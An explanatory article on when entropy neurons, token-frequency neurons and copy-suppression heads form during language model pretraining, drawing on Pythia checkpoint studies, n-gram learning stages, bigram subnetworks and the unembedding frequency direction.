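# When confidence-regulating components form during language model pretraining

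## The components and the training checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this from a large body of text during pretraining, the long first phase of training. Researchers studying finished models have found individual components that adjust how confident the model's predictions are. They understand fairly well what these components do in a finished model, but finding out when they form requires copies of the model from many points in its training.

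### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still often use. A layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron has its own output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector the MLP adds to the residual stream.

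After the last layer comes the final normalisation (LayerNorm, or the simpler RMSNorm), which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. The unembedding matrix then turns the vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over the text of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss, so a component that lowers confidence where the model is overconfident can reduce it.

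### Confidence, calibration and the three components

Confidence, as used here, is how concentrated the next-token probabilities are, and entropy measures it:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest, about 10.8 for GPT-2's vocabulary, when every token is equally likely. Low entropy means high confidence, and confidence can change while the ranking of tokens stays the same. For example, if two tokens have logits 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy is 0.37. Halving both logits changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 and raises the entropy to 0.58.

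Calibration is different from confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 70 percent probability appear 70 percent of the time. A model that ignored context and always output the token frequencies of its training text would be well calibrated on that text, but it would have very little confidence in any prediction. Its average entropy would also equal its average cross-entropy loss, because the loss expected under its own probabilities would match its actual loss. Real models also end up with entropy equal to loss, but at a much lower entropy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that mean entropy equals mean cross-entropy at the end of pretraining for eight Pythia models and four OLMo 2 models, over about two million tokens each. This equality is a weak test of calibration, because overconfidence on one kind of text could offset underconfidence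 on another.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) found that next-token entropy falls throughout pretraining, which means the model grows more confident. The decline doesn't show when any particular component forms, because a model grows more confident just by learning which words tend to follow which, whether or not it has components that regulate confidence.

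Three kinds of dedicated part matter for the question of timing.

- An entropy neuron is a last-layer neuron that changes confidence by adding length to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, with little effect on the ranking of tokens.
- A token-frequency neuron is a last-layer neuron that moves the prediction towards or away from the unigram distribution, meaning the token frequencies of the training text.
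- A copy-suppression head is an attention head that lowers the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already predicting.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) named entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explained how they work and discovered token-frequency neurons. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, are also relevant because they activate some entropy neurons and researchers have determined when they form during training.

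### Saved checkpoints

A training step is one update of a model's weights on one batch of text, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step. To find when a component formed, a researcher runs each checkpoint on the same prompts, measures how strongly the component performs its function, and looks for the first checkpoint at which the measure passes a chosen threshold. The component reached that threshold somewhere between that checkpoint and the one before it.

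Most of the evidence comes from Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models built for studying how language models change during training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and another on a deduplicated copy of it. Within each set, every model saw the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints: step 0, before any training; steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512; and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

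Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at every model size, so each training step uses 2,097,152 tokens. Step 1,000 comes after about 2.1 billion tokens and step 3,000 after about 6.3 billion.

| Step | Tokens seen | Steps since previous checkpoint | Tokens since previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27 billion | 64 | 0.13 billion |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 256 | 0.54 billion |
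| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 488 | 1.02 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 143,000 | 299.89 billion | 1,000 | 2.10 billion |

Checkpoints are very closely spaced at the start of training, and late in training the 1,000-step gap between them is a small fraction of the steps already taken. In between, the schedule is coarse. The amount of text the model has seen roughly doubles from step 512 to step 1,000, and doubles again by step 2,000. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that several kinds of attention head, including copy-suppression heads, emerge in Pythia between about 2 and 8 billion tokens. That range, roughly steps 950 to 3,800, contains only three checkpoints.

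Suppose one component forms at step 1,050 and another at step 1,950, 1.9 billion training tokens later. Both are missing at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, so the checkpoints cannot show which formed first, or therefore whether one needed the other. A component or behaviour that appeared and disappeared between these two checkpoints would be missed. The same problem applies between steps 512 and 1,000.

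*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) addressed the gaps between checkpoints by adding a training run with more frequent ones. It studied the naming task, in which a model should continue "Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the name mentioned only once. Accuracy on this task dips below chance early in training. In the official Pythia model with 160 million parameters (160M), accuracy is lowest at step 2,000. In the added run, which trained a model of the same design and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip, accuracy is lowest at step 2,850. Some of that difference may be real variation between runs. But the official run has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000 or between 2,000 and 3,000, so its accuracy could have been lowest several hundred steps before or after step 2,000.

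The PolyPythia models can be used to check how much the timing of a component's formation varies between training runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new runs at each of five model sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, with different random seeds for the initial weights and batch composition. They kept Pythia's checkpoint schedule. Training was similar across seeds, except for two 410M runs with sudden spikes in the loss. If a component forms at about the same point across seeds, that timing is unlikely to be an accident of one initialisation. No such collection exists for models of 1 billion parameters (1B) or more, so estimates of when their components form usually come from a single run.

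Dahiya and Blondin used two other model families to check whether the change they found in Pythia recurs elsewhere. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released ten GPT-2 runs in two sizes, with 600 checkpoints per run, and Dahiya and Blondin used two of these runs. They also used OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, which also has public checkpoints. For OLMo they compared one early checkpoint with the last, which can show that something changed but hardly when. Step numbers can't be compared directly between families because batch sizes differ. The number of tokens seen is a safer measure, though the training text may also differ.

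### What a date depends on

Even with a checkpoint at every step, the step at which a component formed would depend partly on the measure used. Dahiya and Blondin tracked the attention head that most lowers the repeated name's logit in the finished 160M model. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the share of the head's attention that falls on the repeated name rises from under 0.01 to 0.85, which is 91 percent of its final value. Over the same steps, its direct contribution to that name's logit goes from −0.03 to −1.34, only 22 percent of the final −6.22. If "formed" means reaching half the final value, the head had formed by step 3,000 on the first measure but not on the second. Another measure is ablation, which replaces a component's output (for example, with its average) and records how the prediction changes. The result also depends on the rest of the model, since removing a suppressing head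 matters little when there is not yet much to suppress.

The share of neurons that count as universal also depends on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons with closely matching activations in separately trained models, using five of the Stanford runs at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model exceeded a random baseline by 0.5, and also tried thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, the share of universal neurons rose from 9.6 to 11.3 percent with a threshold of 0.4, from 4.7 to 5.7 percent with 0.5, and from 2.0 to 2.4 percent with 0.6. Most of the rise at 0.5 came by step 200,000, when the share was 5.6 percent.

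The trend is robust to the choice of cut-off, but any date assigned to it would depend on that choice. Depending on the cut-off, universal neurons had reached 5 percent of the total by step 100,000, reached it between steps 100,000 and 200,000, or had still not reached it by step 300,000. Gurnee and colleagues, who devised the measure, concede that there is "no principled threshold" for it.

The evidence on copy suppression depends most on whether a study traces one fixed component or picks the strongest one afresh at each checkpoint. Dahiya and Blondin selected a head at the final checkpoint and traced it back through the earlier ones. This gives a clean history of one head, and noise at early checkpoints cannot affect which head is selected. But if a different head performed copy suppression at, say, step 5,000 and the selected head took over later, this method would date the function too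 late.

A role can pass from one head to another during training. At every checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues searched again for a task's circuit, the smallest set of connected parts that reproduces most of the model's performance on it, and scored the heads in that circuit. In Pythia 160M, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another lost its role in continuing number sequences near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took over. Searching again at each checkpoint accommodates these changes because it tests for any head of the right kind. It is less useful early in training. Tigges and colleagues say that circuits found before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful, so the search could miss a head that already suppressed copies before the task was learnable. They also rescaled each curve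 across checkpoints, which makes the shape of the rise easy to see but omits the behaviour's absolute strength.

A selection rule can also return components that have not formed yet. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identifies entropy neurons by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and keeping the ten whose effect is spread most evenly over the logits. This is reasonable for comparing finished models before and after further training, as the paper does, but at step 0 the rule would still return ten neurons, from random weights. Finding when components form by repeating the selection at each checkpoint therefore requires an absolute criterion or a comparison with the untrained model.

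It also helps to publish how much successive selections overlap, as *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does for a set of neurons in Pythia 1B. The set shrinks from 555 neurons at the first checkpoint examined to 83 at the next. Of those 83, 70 were in the earlier set, so the change is mostly a loss of neurons, with few new ones added.

Researchers have directly tracked copy-suppression heads, by both methods, and induction heads. There appears to be no published study that follows entropy neurons or token-frequency neurons through pretraining checkpoints. In the nearest work, *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) follows a direction in Pythia's unembedding matrix that encodes token frequency. A token-frequency neuron could use this direction, but the direction is not itself a neuron. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025)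 follows last-layer neurons with an unusually large effect on the loss for rare tokens, which may include some token-frequency neurons. Stolfo and colleagues examined only finished models, but they found both kinds of neuron in Pythia 410M and 1B, whose checkpoints are public, so the direct measurement is feasible. Until someone makes it, any date for these neurons must be inferred from the parts they depend on.

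## How models first learn token frequencies and word pairs

A token-frequency neuron can only work in a model that already represents how common each token is. Token frequency is among the first things a language model learns, and soon afterwards it learns bigrams, or which tokens tend to follow the current one. Researchers have dated both stages, mostly by comparing the predictions of saved checkpoints with those of n-gram models, which are based on counts of token sequences. A unigram model always predicts the unigram distribution, which is the overall frequency of each token. A bigram model uses only the current token, and a 5-gram model uses the last four.

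### Why simple statistics come first

Models learn token frequencies early partly because every position in the training text contributes to learning them. At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token i is the model's probability for i, minus 1 if i is the token that came next. Averaged over many positions, this is the model's mean probability for i minus the frequency of i in the text. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 0.00002. If "the" makes up 4 percent of the text, every batch pushes its logit up, whatever the context. By contrast, the model can only learn what follows "lollipop" from the few positions where "lollipop" occurs.

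Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, make a more general argument. They defend the "distributional simplicity bias", the hypothesis that networks first learn to use the low-order moments of their training data, such as means and covariances, and only later the higher-order ones. They write the expected loss as a Taylor series around the mean input μ. For a single input variable x, the series is:

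E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2! · E[(x − μ)²] + L‴(μ)/3! · E[(x − μ)³] + …

Each term after the first multiplies a moment of the data by a derivative of the loss. With many input variables, there is a term for every combination, so the second-order terms include the covariance of every pair. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, moments tend to shrink as their order rises. Their number grows with order, which roughly cancels the shrinkage, but the factorials in the denominators still make the high-order terms small at the start of training. As the network learns, its derivatives become correlated with the moments of the data. The higher-order terms then grow, probably one order after another, starting with the second.

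To apply this to text, Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies are moments. They encode each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token it is, and join the lists end to end. If the only tokens are "apple" and "pear", the sequence "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The mean of the first number over all sequences is the probability that the first token is "apple", which is a unigram statistic. The product of the second and fifth numbers is 1 only when the first token is "pear" and the third is "apple", so its mean is the probability of that combination. For neighbouring positions, these means are bigram frequencies. A second theorem extends the result to the embedding vectors that a model computes with. If two bodies of text have the same n-gram statistics up to some order, their embeddings also have the same moments up to that order.

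The equivalence is a theorem, but the claim that low orders dominate rests only on a plausible argument. That argument assumes that the derivatives of the loss are well behaved at initialisation, and it doesn't estimate how long each stage should last. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks instead favour very frequent patterns, which in natural data may happen to be ones that low-order statistics describe well. Under either explanation, models should learn unigrams before bigrams.

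### Testing Pythia on text with only simple statistics

If the argument is right, an early checkpoint should do fairly well on text that has realistic token frequencies but no other structure. Belrose and colleagues counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile and used the counts to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens. They then measured the loss on these sequences for checkpoints of Pythia models with 14M to 12B parameters. The unigram sequences are random tokens drawn at their frequencies in the Pile. In the bigram sequences, each token plausibly follows the one before, but nothing connects tokens further apart.

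On both kinds of text, the loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point came earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. The rise makes sense if the model has begun to rely on longer contexts, which are misleading in these sequences. The random seed made very little difference. The overall pattern also didn't change consistently when Belrose and colleagues trained new 14M and 70M models with a much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate gradually increases. They found a similar early peak and decline in image classifiers, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to language.

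Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which the model estimates a sequence's statistics from its earlier tokens. If so, the loss should be lower for tokens late in a sequence than for early ones. They checked this at six checkpoints of Pythia 12B. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. Some in-context learning had appeared on unigram text by step 1,000, with more after step 8,000, but it appeared on bigram text only after step 8,000.

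For unigram text, these dates fit the explanation well. For bigram text, several thousand steps separate the start of the second fall from the first sign of in-context learning, so something else probably contributes. Smaller models also got worse again on this text late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models overwrite their early n-gram knowledge with more sophisticated features, while large models have enough capacity for both.

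### From unigram to bigram predictions

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides), and two LSTMs (an older design without attention). At about 200 checkpoints, they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between each model's predictions on ordinary text and the unigram distribution. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. All four models' predictions first approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it.

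For a while, the loss on rare words such as "lollipop" rose even as the overall loss fell. "Lollipop" is rarer than the average token, so a model that has just learned token frequencies gives it a lower probability than an untrained model does.

The models also approached the bigram distribution during the unigram stage, but Chang and Bergen attribute this mainly to the similarity between the two distributions. Better evidence for a bigram stage is that the models kept getting closer to the bigram distribution as they moved away from the unigram one, reached a minimum distance, and then moved away from the bigram distribution too. Chang and Bergen plot these minima but don't give the training steps at which they occurred.

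In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2 models of 124M parameters, saving checkpoints about every 100 steps at first. They correlated each model's surprisal (its loss on each token, in bits) with that of n-gram models. The models were most similar to a unigram model at around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

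Text sampled from these models shows the same progression. At step 100, the models produced "the", a comma or a full stop 99.8 percent of the time. By step 1,000 they were repeating common phrases, and 86.5 percent of completions contained "of the first". Chang and colleagues sampled with a setting that strongly favours the most likely tokens, which exaggerates the repetition. Still, the phrases show that the models had already learned some word pairs when their predictions most resembled raw token frequencies, so the stages overlap.

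The order holds beyond GPT-2. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of Pythia, GPT-2, Mamba and RWKV models. They predicted the log-probability each checkpoint gave a word from the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. In the first phase, the weight on unigram probability rose sharply. In the second, it fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and in the third, both levelled off. When the unigram weight peaked, the three predictors together explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Mamba and RWKV have no transformer-style attention heads, so the phases can't depend on them.

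### Unigram predictions without a unigram component

Token-frequency neurons move predictions towards or away from the unigram distribution, but they need not form during the unigram stage, because a model can predict token frequencies without them. If the final residual stream were the same vector at every position, the unembedding matrix would produce the same logits everywhere, and training could adjust them until softmax returned the token frequencies. An early checkpoint is probably close to this, because it has learned little about context.

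A token-frequency neuron shifts the model's context-based prediction toward or away from the unigram distribution. To detect one, researchers ablate the neuron and measure whether the prediction moves closer to that distribution or further from it. While every prediction is still close to the unigram distribution, the neuron can hardly change the distance, so its role can only become clear once the model uses context to predict better than token frequencies alone would allow.

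Michaelov and colleagues found that mature models still give common words more probability than those words' 5-gram probabilities would justify. Token-frequency neurons might cause this unigram-like pattern, but so might a slight bias spread over many weights. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same surprisal at two points in training by different internal strategies. Liu and colleagues found that the frequency direction in Pythia's unembedding matrix is absent at initialisation but present within a few thousand steps, so a token-frequency neuron could use it from early in training.

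### The weights that predict word pairs

For bigrams, researchers have gone further and looked for the weights responsible. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a small set of a model's weights that predicts bigrams by itself, with all the other weights set to zero. They froze the model and gave each weight an adjustable number, which a sigmoid function turns into a mask value between 0 and 1. The search multiplies each weight by its mask value and adjusts the mask to minimise:

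cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model) + λ · (mean mask value)

The first part rewards bigram predictions, and the second penalises keeping many weights. The sigmoid becomes steeper during the search, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, so each weight ends up either in the subnetwork or out of it. The mask does not cover the embedding and unembedding matrices or the normalisation weights.

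Every Pythia and GPT-2 model tested contained a subnetwork whose surprisals correlated above 0.95 with those of a bigram model. The correlation rose with subnetwork size up to about 10 million weights, then levelled off, whatever the size of the full model. Much smaller subnetworks came close to that maximum. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

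At every checkpoint examined, the first MLP layer holds more of these weights than any other part of the model. Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons are at the opposite end of the network. The subnetwork spreads out somewhat later in training, and by the final checkpoint of Pythia 1B, about 18 percent of it is in attention layers.

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B and estimated how closely a subnetwork of a given size could match bigram predictions at each. With 500,000 weights, the correlation peaked at 0.949 at about step 4,000 and fell to 0.919 by step 143,000. The full model's predictions had been closest to bigram predictions more than 2,000 steps before that peak. Pythia's knowledge of word pairs apparently kept improving after other knowledge had begun to mask it in the full model's predictions. The later decline may mean that training adapted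 some of the same weights to subtler predictions. The lag matters for dating components because a behaviour can be most visible well before the weights behind it work best.

However, the search can find bigram predictions in weights that never learned them. In an untrained Pythia 1B, with no penalty on size, it reached a correlation of 0.896. When Chang and Bergen put the trained embedding and unembedding matrices into an otherwise random model, the correlation reached 0.986, close to the fully trained model's 0.987. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the embeddings, and the peak at step 4,000 may partly reflect when they matured.

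Ablation gives stronger evidence that the trained model uses these particular weights. Removing the bigram subnetwork raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork that the same method had selected to preserve the model's full predictions. Removing a random set of weights of the same size had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, a model repeated a single frequent token. But Chang and Bergen don't claim that a full model first makes a bigram prediction internally and then refines it.

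### A statistical phase and a feature phase

The loss falls very quickly in these early stages. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that for Pythia 160M it drops from 11.0 at step 2 to 8.2 at step 128 and 5.4 at step 1,000. To learn what happens inside the model over that time, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, studied 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. They used a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activations as sums of a few features, each a direction that represents some pattern in the text.

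The crosscoder takes the activations of all 32 checkpoints on the same token and produces one shared list of active features. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately, using a separate vector for each feature at each checkpoint. Training penalises unnecessary length in these vectors, so a feature that a checkpoint lacks gets a vector close to zero there. Comparing the lengths of a feature's vectors across checkpoints therefore shows how the feature grows.

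Most features followed one of two courses. Some were present in the random initial weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000. Features also changed direction sharply at about that point, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions.

Well before then, the model's overall token and bigram frequencies had come close to those in the data, and its loss had approached the lowest achievable by predicting from unigram or bigram frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues conclude that training has a statistical learning phase, in which the model mostly fits these frequencies, followed by a feature learning phase. This agrees with the turning point that Belrose and colleagues found at about step 1,000 using a very different method. Pythia has few checkpoints around that step, so we can't date the change more precisely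 from either result.

The feature phase is long. In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that respond to repeated sequences mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features and found that more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31). They applied their crosscoders to only a middle layer of each model, so their results can't show when last-layer neurons began to regulate confidence.

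### The stages in steps and tokens

The timing differs between training runs. The GPT-2 models of Chang and colleagues most resembled a unigram model after 33 million tokens, while Pythia's loss on unigram text was lowest after at least 130 million. Counted in training steps instead of tokens, GPT-2 was the later of the two. One likely reason is the learning rate, which in the GPT-2 runs had reached only a tenth of its maximum by step 1,000.

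Michaelov and colleagues also found that models that saw about 0.5 million tokens per step generally entered each phase in fewer steps than Pythia models, which saw about 2 million, so the number of tokens did not explain the timing any better than the number of steps. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller GPT-2 model went through them before the larger one. The order of the phases is therefore much more reliable than any single timing given below.

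| Stage | Model | Step | Tokens seen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is almost all "the", commas and full stops | GPT-2, 124M | 100 | 3.3 million | Chang and colleagues |
| Predictions are closest to unigram | GPT-2, 124M | about 1,000 | 33 million | Chang and colleagues |
| Loss is at its early low on unigram text, then on bigram text | Pythia, 14M to 12B | 64 to 256 | 0.13 to 0.54 billion | Belrose and colleagues |
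| Loss on both texts stops rising and starts to fall again | Pythia, 14M to 12B | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Belrose and colleagues |
| Some in-context learning of unigram statistics | Pythia 12B | by 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Belrose and colleagues |
| Most new features begin to form | Pythia 160M and 6.9B | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Ge and colleagues |
| Full model's predictions are closest to bigram | Pythia 1B | before about 2,000 | under 4.2 billion | Chang and Bergen |
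| Bigram subnetwork is at its best | Pythia 1B | about 4,000 | 8.4 billion | Chang and Bergen |
| In-context learning of bigram statistics | Pythia 12B | after 8,000 | over 16.8 billion | Belrose and colleagues |

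## Token-frequency neurons and when models represent token frequency

When a language model is uncertain about the next token, its prediction tends to resemble the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues measured this in Pythia 410M over 10,000 tokens and found that higher-entropy predictions had a smaller KL divergence from the unigram distribution. A component that controls how far predictions are from this distribution would therefore also affect confidence, so they searched the last layer for neurons that do this.

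### The frequency direction

A model's logits for a vocabulary of V tokens form a vector with V entries. The frequency direction v is a fixed vector of the same length. Each token's entry is the logarithm of its frequency f in the training text, minus the average of those logarithms over the vocabulary:

v(i) = log f(i) − (1/V) Σⱼ log f(j)

Suppose a language has only three tokens, with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, which average −1.34. Subtracting that average from each logarithm gives v, which is about (0.83, 0.14, −0.96). If a model's logits were v, softmax would return the three frequencies, because subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Adding a positive multiple of v to any logits makes common tokens more likely and rare tokens less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse.

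The average gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, so rare tokens affect v as much as common ones. This makes tokens that never occur a problem, since zero has no logarithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counted every token in Pythia's training text of about 300 billion tokens and found that 50,063 of the tokenizer's 50,277 entries occur at least once. A researcher has to leave out the other 214 or assign them some small frequency. That frequency matters because even a token that occurs once in 300 billion has a log frequency of about −26, compared with about −3 for a token that makes up 4 percent of the text.

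### Finding the neurons that use it

To test a neuron, Stolfo and colleagues replace its activation with its average over a sample of text, which changes the logits from l to l′. They then measure the change in loss in two ways. The total effect is the average absolute change in loss when the model uses l′. The direct effect is the average absolute change that remains after they restore the logits' original component along v:

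l″ = l′ + ((l·v − l′·v) / ‖v‖²) v

The corrected logits l″ keep every change the ablation caused except the one along the frequency direction. If a neuron works mainly through that direction, the correction undoes most of the ablation's effect, so the neuron's direct effect is much smaller than its total effect.

In the three-token language, suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the first token comes next, so the loss is 0.408. Ablating a neuron changes the logits to (1.5, 1.2, 0.3) and raises the loss to 0.714. The correction adds 0.41 times v, which gives logits of about (1.84, 1.26, −0.10) and a loss of 0.530. The total effect at this position is about 0.31 and the direct effect is about 0.12, so 60 percent of the neuron's effect goes through the frequency direction.

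In general, this fraction is 1 minus the direct effect divided by the total effect. It can be negative when a neuron's effect along v partly cancels its other effects. A neuron that does almost nothing could still have a high fraction, so Stolfo and colleagues also measured how much ablating each neuron changed the KL divergence between the unigram distribution and the model's prediction. Token-frequency neurons score high on both measures.

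### Results in finished models

Stolfo and colleagues chose Pythia 410M because its training text, the Pile, was public. They took token frequencies from the Pile and ran the ablations on 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. A group of last-layer neurons had a substantial part of their effect through the frequency direction. Ablating them changed the divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did.

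They also found token-frequency neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where about 60 percent of the neurons' effect went through the frequency direction. In Pythia 1B, these neurons again changed the divergence about as much as entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the divergence much more, so token-frequency neurons may matter less in that model. The GPT-2 result is also less certain because OpenAI never released the training text, so Stolfo and colleagues estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public substitute.

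The most closely examined neuron is number 417 in layer 23, the last layer of Pythia 410M. When neuron 23.417 is more active, the model's prediction moves towards the unigram distribution and its entropy rises. This slightly increases the loss where the model's top prediction is correct. The neuron's output has a negative component along v, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, although a neuron that moves predictions towards the unigram distribution might be expected to have a positive component.

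### Why suppressing common tokens can help match their frequencies

This is possible if the model's prediction already favours common tokens too much. In the three-token language, logits of 1.5v give probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Subtracting 0.5v leaves v, which gives exactly the token frequencies, and the entropy rises from 0.74 to 0.90. If the logits were 0.5v instead, subtracting 0.5v would make all three tokens equally likely, which is further from the token frequencies.

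A short calculation gives the general rule. Let D be the KL divergence of the model's prediction p from the unigram distribution f, in the direction that Stolfo and colleagues used. If we add a small multiple a of v to the logits, D changes at the rate:

dD/da = Σᵢ p(i) v(i) − Σᵢ f(i) v(i)

The right-hand side is the average of v under the model's prediction minus its average under the unigram distribution. It measures how much more weight the prediction puts on common tokens than the unigram distribution does. If the difference is positive, subtracting v brings the prediction closer to the unigram distribution, and if it is negative, adding v does.

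Stolfo and colleagues conclude from neuron 23.417 that the model is, on average, biased to predict common tokens more often than their frequencies warrant. That may be too general. If the model's mean probability for each token equalled the token's frequency, as training encourages, this bias would average zero over the training text. The neuron could still have its observed effect if it were most active at positions where the bias is positive. The plot of its effect also covers only positions where the model's top prediction was correct, and common tokens are probably overrepresented there. Differences between C4 and the Pile might contribute too.

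The neuron's effect on confidence also depends on the context. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each followed by an exact repeat, and tracked six token-frequency neurons. The activations of four of them rose substantially during the repeat. Resetting neuron 417, 3412 or 87 to its average level raised entropy, so in this setting these neurons were making the model more confident. For neuron 417, this is the opposite of its effect on ordinary text. A likely reason is that the model has already put most of the probability on the token that came next the first time, and suppressing common tokens removes the main alternatives.

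### When the unembedding matrix encodes frequency

A neuron can push the logits along v only if the unembedding matrix turns some direction in the residual stream into roughly that pattern of logits. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, give a reason to expect such a direction. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream. The token's log probability is this logit minus a term that is the same for every token. Averaged over a large body of text, the log probability of token w is therefore:

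mean log p(w) = (row of w) · (mean final state) − constant

A token's average log probability is a linear function of the token's row. Cho and colleagues replace this average with the log of the average probability, an approximation that works well when a token's logits don't vary much between contexts. Tokens that the model predicts often should then have rows that lie further along one common direction.

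They tested this with a linear regression that predicted the log of each token's average output probability from its row. The fit was good in every fully trained GPT-type model they tested, with an adjusted R² of 0.86 for Pythia 2.8B, 0.88 for GPT-J and 0.89 for GPT-2. A control regression with random values gave about 0.001. They also edited individual rows along the fitted direction to make a token up to 20 times more or less likely. The probabilities changed by close to the intended amounts, with little effect on other tokens, so the direction has a causal role.

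To study the training dynamics, they replaced the model's output probabilities with token frequencies estimated from 14.3 billion tokens of the Pile, then repeated the regression on the unembedding matrix of each Pythia checkpoint. Log frequency could be read off the matrix from very early in training. The fit was slightly better in larger models, but the timing was almost the same at every size.

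In Pythia 1B, Cho and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from their initial values towards their final ones. The frequency encoding appeared before this measure showed clear progress, around when the weights began to converge. They plot these results without naming an onset step, so their study supports no timing more precise than "very early". *The Direction of Ignorance* found a frequency direction within the first few thousand steps, which is consistent with this.

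The regression finds a set of weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream, whose dot product with a token's row approximates the token's log frequency. These weights define a direction in the residual stream. Apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation, a neuron that wrote along this direction would raise each logit roughly in proportion to the token's log frequency. An R² of 0.86 would correspond to a correlation of 0.93 between the resulting logits and v. The output side of the network could therefore support a token-frequency neuron from very early in training.

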